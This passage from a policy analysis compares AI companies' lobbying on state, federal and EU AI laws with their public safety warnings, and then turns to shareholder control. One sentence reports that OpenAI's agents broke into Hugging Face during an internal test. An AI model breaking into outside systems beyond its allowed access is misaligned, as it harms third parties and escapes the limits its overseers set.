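| Anthropic | Signed the code | Neutral on the final bill | Endorsed before it passed | Criticised the bill; welcomed the law | Opposes it without strong federal standards |
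| Google | Lobbied to narrow it; signed the code | Opposed unless amended | – | – | Supports it, with light federal rules |
| Meta | Lobbied to narrow it; refused to sign the code | Registered concerns | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed the legislature | – | Supports it |
| Microsoft | Lobbied to narrow it; signed the code | – | – | – | Its lobbyists backed a ban on state laws in 2025 |

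Google and Microsoft argued in Europe that the duties should fall on companies that put a general-purpose model to a risky use, not on its developer. OpenAI made a similar case to EU officials in a 2022 paper, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. TIME published the paper in June 2023, about a month after Altman had asked the Senate to require licences. Meta said it refused to sign the code because it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

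OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that rules for frontier models should be left to the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. This was consistent with Altman's earlier request for a federal licence, although no federal safety law was close to passing. Meta objected that the bill would make developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, liable for what other people did with them. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", without formally endorsing it.

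Lehane's claim that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 appears to be true only of the period after the bill became law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025. In a letter to Newsom that August, the company argued that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The final law largely meets this objection, because its main duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path to "harmonization with the federal government", according to a letter opposing pre-emption by Matsui (2025), a member of Congress from California.

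Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. The company said it would prefer a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. It was less supportive of the RAISE Act. In 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies.

The gap between words and lobbying is clearest on the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta backed the ban, though it included no federal safety rules. A company that had proposed licences in 2023 could reasonably have asked for one national law to replace fifty state ones, but this ban would have left most AI safety to the companies themselves. Amodei publicly called it too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, Broadband Breakfast reports.

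### Lobbying budgets and super PACs

Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $2.9 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic spent $1.6 million, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

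These totals cover lobbying on every subject. Meta also lobbied on encryption and children's safety, and Anthropic on its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that the filings do not show which side a company took. Climate lobbying filings have the same limit. The bigger spender is also not necessarily the one fighting regulation, since Anthropic has outspent OpenAI all year.

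Election spending was much larger than lobbying spending. Anthropic and OpenAI together reported about $9.4 million of lobbying from January to September, the sum of the half-year totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and the third-quarter figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Leading the Future, the super PAC network that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helps fund, spent at least $54 million on the November midterms. Its rival Public First, which supports stricter regulation and whose backers include Anthropic, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Both figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

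The midterm figures, which leave out some of the spending, show that not all the money went toward opposing regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all of it did. Meta launched two super PACs and pledged "tens of millions" of dollars through one of them to state candidates friendly to AI.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future said that laws like his would "slow American progress and open the door for China". It spent $8 million against him in the June primary, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. OpenAI now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, but its president, Brockman, helped fund the campaign against the law's sponsor. If Brockman gave as a private individual, as OpenAI says, the conflict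 is between the company and its president. OpenAI's support for the law would still be more credible if he had publicly objected to the campaign.

Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. By autumn, AI money had become a liability for candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that a bipartisan backlash was making the AI super PACs change tactics. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules that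 same month, but the timing alone does not show that Brockman had changed his mind.

### What the trade associations asked for

Three associations opposed the RAISE Act in 2025: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Amazon, Google and Meta; Tech:NYC, which represents those three and Microsoft; and the AI Alliance, to which Meta belongs. Microsoft was in a similar position over the Inflation Reduction Act, when it did not publicly contradict the US Chamber of Commerce. The case against Google and Meta depends less on their associations, because both also objected to SB 1047 under their own names.

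The CCIA makes a mainly economic case for pre-emption. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. He expects almost all of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, and the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions. The CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said in December 2026 that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wanted a consistent national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). One might expect a member that has called AI a possible cause of human extinction to ask the CCIA to weigh that risk as well.

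### The turn of autumn 2026

OpenAI had begun to change its position before September. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed a federal framework that builds on the state laws. According to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the commentator thezvi, the framework would require audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and in exchange Congress would pre-empt state laws on frontier safety. A week later, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without strong federal standards and to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

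In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. In August the company asked California to expand SB 53 to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test models. On 9 September it called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, which sets up a process for approving independent safety assessors. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer federal assessments but supported the bill because Congress had not acted. That is consistent with an honest preference for federal law.

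However, OpenAI endorsed all four bills only after they had passed the legislature. The endorsements still had some value, because Newsom could have vetoed the bills, as he did SB 1047. But they came too late to help the bills in committee or in a close vote.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, board oversight and external audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company can sign it and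 still oppose a law that would require the same things.

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is a better test. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. The version introduced in July would also have stopped states from adding new duties in those three areas. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes think tanks and advocacy groups praising the bill but no AI developers, though this doesn't mean that developers oppose it. TechNet, an association of technology executives, welcomed the bill's introduction but did not endorse the bill.

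*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rewrite Trahan outlined in November would leave stricter state laws in place and make developers disclose work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

OpenAI's statements on the rewrite are mixed. In July Lehane warned of "policy creep" and wrote that states should not be asked to manage major national security risks. In September he wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". OpenAI's lobbying on the pre-emption clause will show which position it holds.

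### Two studies of AI industry influence

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for signs of regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence produces policy that serves private interests at the public's expense. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews about how companies influence US policy with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each interviewee a list of possible methods of influence and asked which mattered most. The experts named agenda-setting, such as telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, in 15 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13. They named donations in only four, though donations would probably rank higher after the 2026 midterms.

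Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none, but most did not think regulatory capture had already happened. Citing press reports, the researchers write that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two of the European experts thought large companies had more control over associations' decisions.

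The study is useful as a record of what insiders noticed, but it cannot show how common each method is. The researchers interviewed nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose models, and they relied partly on convenience sampling and personal referrals. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some of their answers. The interviews took place before most of the fight over SB 1047 and long before SB 53, so they don't cover the companies' conduct on those bills.

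The Edinburgh-led study, published in 2026, covered 100 news stories from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Its researchers found 249 cases that fitted 27 patterns of "corporate capture". The most common patterns included attempts to control the narrative, especially by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and disputed interpretations of privacy, copyright, competition and labour law, according to the University of Edinburgh.

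The count depends on what journalists chose to cover, and four large events attract more lobbying stories than an ordinary month does. The patterns also group together very different conduct. Retaliating against a whistleblower is wrong whatever the company believes, but a company that says a rule will slow innovation may be sincere and even correct. The researchers say they cannot show that attempts at capture cause citizens to lose influence. They also did not compare each company's lobbying with its own warnings, so the study is evidence that AI companies use familiar tactics, but not that their lobbying contradicts what they say about risk.

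### Which explanation fits

OpenAI's paper to EU officials is the best evidence that an AI company sent different messages to different audiences, because in it OpenAI privately asked for lighter regulation than Altman supported in his public testimony. OpenAI's later conduct fits that explanation less well, because it argued against SB 53 in an open letter.

OpenAI may have changed its position in 2026 because the rules it now supports would burden its rivals more. It said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", then asked California to require similar ones of other developers. OpenAI already has these safeguards, so it would lose little from such a law, while a rival without them could lose a lot. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought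 the protections might also be necessary. But OpenAI wants frontier rules to exempt start-ups and small developers, so the rivals with most to lose would be other large companies. The hack also gave OpenAI a good reason to change its mind. If OpenAI supported a rule that burdened it more than its rivals, that would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

Separate departments are unlikely to explain the gap between warnings and lobbying at OpenAI, where the same senior executives issue the warnings and make the requests to government. That explanation is more plausible at Google and Microsoft, where the people who signed the extinction statement ran research or technology rather than lobbying. But by 2026 the press had been reporting the gap for three years, and neither company's board could easily claim not to know about it.

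Honest disagreement about how to regulate AI explains Anthropic's lobbying better than it explains other companies'. Anthropic named disclosure as its preferred first step, supported a bill that required it, opposed the ban on state laws and paid into a campaign for stricter rules. But these positions also matched its interests. Anthropic already published a safety framework of the kind SB 53 requires, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies may want laws that turn their existing practices into duties for competitors. Its request for compulsory independent testing is stronger evidence of sincerity, because the results could delay its own products. Meta's objection to liability for open models also matched its interests, since it was then the best-known American developer of such models. But Meta made the argument openly and had never endorsed licensing,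 so its objection is poor evidence of a gap between its words and its lobbying.

### Differences from the oil companies

Oil companies that accepted climate science were accepting the findings of outside scientists, whereas AI companies produce much of the evidence of danger themselves. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the Hugging Face attack before citing it to argue for stricter rules. AI companies' warnings are therefore unusually strong evidence against them when they oppose a law. But a company could also close the gap between its words and its lobbying by warning less, and the public would then lose information that nobody else has.

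AI developers also differ more than the oil majors did in what they ask for. The oil majors disagreed about how far to distance themselves from the American Petroleum Institute, but Anthropic funded one side of a primary and OpenAI's president funded the other. A remedy that treats the AI industry as a bloc would put as much pressure on companies whose lobbying already fits their warnings as on those whose lobbying does not.

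Some critics doubt the warnings themselves, and some of these critics say companies talk about catastrophe to get rules that only they can afford to follow. Wei and colleagues observe that companies which make this accusation often have their own interests to protect. Only three of their interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition, and one expert thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model already costs billions of dollars. If the accusation is right, the companies should support demanding laws, whereas the complaint about a say-do gap is that they oppose them. Both criticisms can be true of one company at different times, but not of its position on a single bill.

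In the other version, the companies risk little by giving warnings. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* points out that AI companies can propose sweeping policies that are unlikely to pass and still claim that they warned Washington. The ExxonMobil lobbyist Keith McCoy said something similar about his company's support for a carbon tax. Such proposals will become riskier for the companies in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. But a bill would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a company could support a strict one without much fear that it would become law.

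## What AI lobbying could be measured against

To show that a company's lobbying contradicts its warnings, an observer needs to know which policies would reduce the danger. InfluenceMap could largely rely on others for this when it scored climate lobbying. Governments had agreed on a numerical goal, the IPCC had worked out how fast emissions must fall to meet it, and public bodies in each country were drafting policies to carry out national climate plans. Scientific reports cover AI's risks, but governments have not agreed on a goal or committed to reaching one.

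The IPCC doesn't recommend policies, but once governments had chosen a temperature limit, InfluenceMap could work out which measures would help meet it. AI policy has no equivalent goal. Even if governments agreed to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe below one in 10,000 a year, nobody could yet work out which laws would achieve that, because no accepted model links licences or compulsory incident reports to the probability of a catastrophe.

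### Two scientific assessments

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Advisers for that edition were nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The United States did not nominate anyone, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are all based there. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). All five companies had a chance to comment on a draft, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the science later but doesn't commit them to supporting any law.

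The report leaves open when governments should act. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. A company that calls a safety bill premature and a campaigner who calls it overdue can both cite that passage.

The UN General Assembly created a second body in 2025, a scientific panel of 40 experts. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". American companies could cite that objection if anyone used the panel's work to judge their lobbying.

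The mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", the same words the IPCC uses. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary promises, and finds only limited evidence of how well they work in practice. The panel favours combining binding law with voluntary measures, but a company could claim to meet that advice by supporting almost any law. The panel is not allowed to consider military uses of AI. It plans a separate brief on governance instruments and their effectiveness, and its first comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). If the brief shows which instruments work, it will come closer than anything now available to the IPCC's findings on climate policy.

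Observers can already use both assessments to check what companies tell legislators about AI. The UN panel writes, for instance, that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. A lobbyist would contradict the panel by assuring a committee that developers had solved this problem, but not by admitting the problem and still opposing a bill.

### Codes, laws and bills

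The EU's code of practice is much more specific, and of the five companies only Meta refused to sign it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But the code covers how developers handle their own models, so it doesn't settle whether California needs a law too or whether future laws should be stricter than Europe's.

The code is most useful for testing complaints about cost. A company that has accepted a duty in Europe can't easily call the same duty unworkable in New York. OpenAI invited this comparison when it asked California to accept the code in place of state rules. It could still fairly object to reporting the same facts to several governments in different formats.

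Laws already in force have the authority of the legislatures that passed them, and they state clearly what a company must do. But their passage doesn't show that those duties are enough. A company that accepted every existing law and opposed every new one would score perfectly on this benchmark. Lobbying may also have weakened the law before it took effect. New York's governor, for example, signed a milder RAISE Act than the legislature had passed. A company that had asked for the weaker text would look like a supporter if measured against the signed version.

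InfluenceMap avoids this problem by comparing companies with the government's original proposal. But it only uses proposals from a "mandated body", its term for a body responsible for carrying out a country's climate plan. Individual legislators have written many of the main American AI bills, and their own governments may disagree with them. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it, and either decision could count as the state's position.

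National governments disagree as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* says they acted on AI in 2025 "but not in the same direction", as the first bans in the EU's AI Act took effect and the United States moved towards deregulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the US federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. InfluenceMap can still use the IPCC's findings when a government rejects the Paris Agreement, but an AI scorer who stopped using federal policy would have no equivalent findings.

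The international AI summits are unlikely to produce a common goal soon. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues write in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) that the summits still rely on informal structures and an ad hoc secretariat, and that each host largely sets the agenda.

### One position, four scores

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and argued that the federal government should make the rules for frontier models. The table gives illustrative scores for that position against four benchmarks, using InfluenceMap's scale of −2 to +2.

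| Benchmark | How the position compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as the legislature passed it | OpenAI opposed the bill | −2 |
| Federal policy since 2025 | OpenAI agreed that states should leave frontier AI to Washington | +1 |
| International AI Safety Report | The report recommends neither a state law nor a federal one | No score |
| OpenAI's own request in May 2023 for a federal licensing agency | OpenAI still wanted federal rules | +1 |

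If the scale converts linearly to a score out of 100, −2 becomes 0 and +1 becomes 75. OpenAI would therefore look like either a determined opponent of AI safety policy or a fairly reliable supporter, depending on the benchmark. The three scores would average 50, which would not accurately represent any of them.

The last score is also open to dispute. No federal safety law was close to passing in 2024, so defeating SB 1047 left developers without the duties it would have imposed. An observer who considers what a company wants in the meantime, as well as in the end, could reasonably change the +1 to −1. A published score would have to state whether it counts what the company wants in the meantime.

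### A company's own words

Judging a company by its past statements avoids much of the argument about which policies are right. People who think talk of extinction is nonsense and people who think extinction is likely can both check whether a company that asked for licences later opposed a bill that required them. The company also chose the standard itself, so it can't complain that a critic imposed one, as FuelsEurope did about its climate score. And legislators who relied on a company's warnings have good reason to want to know whether it meant them, even if the policy it asked for was bad.

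AI companies' lobbying can be measured only against specific statements, and the 2023 statement on extinction is too general. OpenAI's September 2026 promise to support state legislation until Congress acts is much easier to compare with its lobbying, as is Anthropic's request for compulsory independent testing of the most powerful models.

The main objection to this benchmark is that it rewards companies that promise nothing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index ranks the French developer Mistral last of nine companies and criticises its leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI. If Mistral lobbied against every safety law, there would be little or no gap between its words and its lobbying. Anthropic, which has the highest overall grade, has made many more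 promises that observers can hold it to.

The benchmark may also encourage companies to withdraw promises. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Those pledges concerned the companies' own conduct, but a company could withdraw a request for regulation just as easily.

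Two rules would reduce the problem. First, a scorer would report how much a company has promised separately from how well its lobbying matches those promises, so that a company with no promises gets a blank for the match instead of a high score. Second, it would keep promises on the record until the company explains why it changed its mind. InfluenceMap's three-year limit on evidence is sensible for lobbying, because positions change. If an AI scorer applied the same limit to promises, Altman's 2023 request for licences would already count for little, and OpenAI would not have had to explain what became of it.

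Even with both rules, such a score would measure only whether a company's lobbying matched its words, so a company could score perfectly while lobbying for bad policy.

### Measures that many already accept

InfluenceMap produced useful scores even though climate policy, like AI policy, was never settled. By this argument, an AI benchmark doesn't need agreement on how dangerous AI is or on the best overall policy, if enough people accept a few measures.

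There is some agreement of this kind. CSIS sees "signs of an emerging consensus" on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and cites bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The RAISE Act, the federal FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's policy proposal of June 2026 all include reporting of serious incidents. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in a discussion of that summer's meetings generally agreed that AI systems need independent evaluation beyond what government institutes do. In September, six companies promised external audits in the White House accord.

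An observer could score companies on these measures alone. For incident reporting, the observer would check whether a company asked legislators to shorten or lengthen the list of incidents it must report, to give it more time to report them, or to keep the reports secret. These requests would usually show clearly whether the company was trying to strengthen or weaken the rule.

This approach leaves out the most contested issues. The dispute over SB 1047 was largely about liability, and the dispute in Congress is about whether states may go further than a federal law. A company could support incident reports, get full marks, and still spend millions of dollars opposing liability. The agreement may also be partly a result of lobbying, since legislators who saw SB 1047 fail had good reason to write bills that companies would tolerate. A high score would therefore reveal little about a company,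 but a low score would be strong evidence of a gap, especially if the company had itself endorsed the measure.

Safety frameworks and incident reporting are probably the best place to start. Each company's specific promises could serve as a second benchmark for everything else. Publishing the two results separately would avoid adding up scores that measure different things.

### Existing ratings

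The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known attempt to grade AI companies. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. According to Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, they break down as follows:

- information sharing (10 indicators)
- current harms (9)
- risk assessment (6)
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety (4)
- governance and accountability (4)

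The institute's staff collect public evidence and send the companies a survey. Five of the nine completed it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Seven outside experts then grade each domain from A to F, and the institute averages their grades.

The institute does not grade lobbying as a separate domain, so a company's positions on bills can affect its grade only as part of a broader one. It nevertheless concludes that public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI differ from their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. It advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. This applies the self-consistency benchmark, but the institute does not score the result. Its evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, so it does not cover OpenAI's later call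 for mandatory federal rules.

InfluenceMap designed its system so that different researchers would reach the same score from the same evidence. The institute's seven experts each decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company that disputed its grade would therefore have much less to check than FuelsEurope had when it challenged InfluenceMap's scoring of particular letters. One of the experts also runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. These facts don't make the grades wrong, and experts can notice things that a fixed formula misses.

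AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scores companies on actions they could take to make AI safer. In an archived version from July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) scored Google DeepMind at 26%, Anthropic at 14%, and OpenAI and Meta at 0% on planning for dangerous capabilities. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. He keeps a separate page on companies' policy advocacy.

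When a reader suggested asking AI companies about their stance on government policy, Stein-Perlman replied in *Questions for labs* that it can sometimes be fine for a company to say somewhat different things in public and in private. This is a reasonable caution for anyone measuring the gap between a company's words and its lobbying, because a company might publicly support a strict bill and privately tell its sponsor which compromise it could accept, without trying to deceive anyone.

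Others have used a list from a government or an advocacy group. In October 2023 the British government published 42 best practices for frontier AI safety. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, found that leading companies were not meeting them, but the list does not cover lobbying. The *AI Legislation Scorecard* (2024), from the American privacy group EPIC, rates bills rather than companies, based on limits on data collection, testing duties, bans on particularly harmful uses and strong enforcement. An observer could use it to rate a bill and then score companies on whether they supported that bill, but the result would depend on EPIC's priorities. A bill that dealt only with catastrophic risk might get a poor rating for leaving out personal data, and a company that opposed it would then look better than it should.

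### What lobbying filings leave out

Whichever benchmark observers choose, they also need to know what companies asked for, and US federal lobbying reports are as little help on AI as on climate. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations to report who lobbied for them, on which subjects and for how much money, but doesn't require them to state their position.

The subjects are also hard to separate. cainhillier's *Feeling the Elephant* describes a lobbying report from the last quarter of 2024, when Microsoft paid one Washington firm $60,000. The report lists artificial intelligence alongside cloud computing, privacy, supply chain security, government surveillance, competition policy, two patent bills and other subjects. A reader can't tell which of these the lobbyists spent their time on or which officials they met. For climate lobbying, Leippold and colleagues assumed that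 each subject in a report cost the same. If this report covered ten subjects, that method would assign $6,000 to AI, but the true figure could be almost nothing or nearly all of the $60,000.

Keyword searches don't solve the problem because, as cainhillier found, "safety" in a technology company's report can mean protecting children from harmful content or preventing AI models from escaping human control. Pre-emption of state AI laws became a major issue only in mid-2025, so most earlier reports that mentioned federal pre-emption concerned financial institutions.

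Leippold and colleagues inferred a company's side from its executives' donations to the parties. That would work badly for AI, because the parties are less clearly divided on it than on climate. Almost every senator voted against the ban on state AI laws, and a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature passed it. Donations to the AI super PACs would be a better guide, since Leading the Future and Public First campaign for opposing policies. However, gifts from individuals such as Greg Brockman don't necessarily show what their companies want.

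California's record on SB 1047 labels companies' positions, such as "oppose unless amended" for Google and "support if amended" for Anthropic. The labels are short, and a company could choose a mild one to hide strong opposition. But they still reveal more about what each company wanted than a federal report that lists the bill's number and a sum of money.

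## Who has leverage over AI developers

Investors could press oil companies over their lobbying because outside shareholders had enough votes to defeat management. Few AI developers give outside shareholders that power. Founders control the votes at Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, and OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the offering, more than any company before it, and another $26 billion privately from companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reports that Elon Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into the rocket maker SpaceX earlier that year. SpaceX listed in June.

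OpenAI filed confidentially to go public that same month, but said it had plans that were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). By November it did not intend to list before 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | Who can overrule outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|
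| Anthropic | Listed in November | Its seven co-founders on most votes; a trust on most board seats |
| OpenAI | Private | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed in June | Elon Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Listed | No single holder |

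### Founders, a trust and a foundation

Anthropic's outside shareholders can't outvote its Long-Term Benefit Trust or its co-founders. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes the Trust, which elects and removes a majority of the directors (currently four of seven) and whose trustees should have no financial interest in the company. The co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Holders of Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, together have the remaining 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The co-founders own only about 10% of the company.

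According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first confidential draft of the prospectus gave control to the Trust alone, and Anthropic added the founders' share in a later draft. If the founders cannot agree, their share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes, so outside shareholders could decide the result. That will seldom happen, because a majority of the seven founders is enough to direct the share. The share has no fixed expiry date, but it lapses after a transition period if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

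Anthropic, like OpenAI, is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This legal form lets directors put safety ahead of profit but hardly compels them to. Under Delaware law, holders of $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue over how directors balance these interests, but a director who made an informed and disinterested decision will usually win. Anthropic's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, doesn't settle whether the company should support any particular bill.

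When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and later funding rounds will have reduced both stakes. The Foundation can keep control as its stake shrinks, because that control comes from its right to choose the board.

Musk's control of SpaceX is tighter still. His Class B shares have ten votes each, and Class B holders elect most of the board. Wang and Binnie (2026) report in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* that only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told them this was uncommon, because boards usually make that decision. Shareholders will also struggle to take SpaceX to court. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* explains that they must together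 hold 3% of the stock to sue. At SpaceX's offer price, 3% was worth about $53 billion.

### A resolution that owners support and still lose

Suppose a shareholder asks Anthropic to publish a yearly comparison of its lobbying with its warnings about AI. The founders oppose the resolution, every Class A share votes, and 64.2% of those votes are in favour, the level of support that ExxonMobil's climate lobbying resolution won in 2021. The result would be:

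in favour: 0.642 × 49.9% = 32.0%

against: 50.1% + (0.358 × 49.9%) = 68.0%

Even if every Class A holder supported the resolution, it would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. In practice, some shareholders don't vote. If only 80% of Class A shares were voted, all in favour, support would be about 44%.

SpaceX's shareholders would do much worse in a vote against Elon Musk. Before the listing he held 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*. If all the other shareholders, who owned 57.5% of the company, had voted against him, they would have lost by about five to one.

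A losing vote can still put some pressure on a company. Since the founders' share always has 50.1% of Anthropic's voting power, anyone could work out roughly how the other shareholders voted and publish the figure. But the resolution might not return, because after two earlier attempts a proposal needs 25% of the total vote to qualify again, which at Anthropic means just over half of the Class A votes. Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares at the listing cannot file a resolution until November 2027, and by then the SEC may have abolished the rule that lets shareholders file them.

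### Votes at the older technology companies

Meta's shareholders regularly propose giving every share one vote, and the proposal always fails because Zuckerberg controls the result. A proposal for Meta to report on how it oversees the data used in its AI also failed in 2025. In autumn 2026, a lawsuit in Delaware challenged a change to Meta's share structure that would preserve Zuckerberg's control, Legal 500 reports.

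Founder control can leave a company exposed to a risk that its shareholders have pointed out. Activist shareholders raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The settlement suggests that the activists had identified a financial risk to the company, but their resolutions had not made Meta act on it.

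Tesla, Musk's other large company, has one vote per share, and a shareholder proposal there won 49% of the vote in November 2025. Microsoft and Amazon also have no controlling founder, so a resolution on AI lobbying could pass at either company, as the climate resolutions did at Chevron and ExxonMobil. Lobbyists for Microsoft and Amazon backed the 2025 ban on state AI laws, which gives shareholders a specific position to ask about. These two companies are therefore the best places to try the shareholder resolutions used on climate lobbying, though the median US resolution on lobbying won only about 15% of the vote in 2026.

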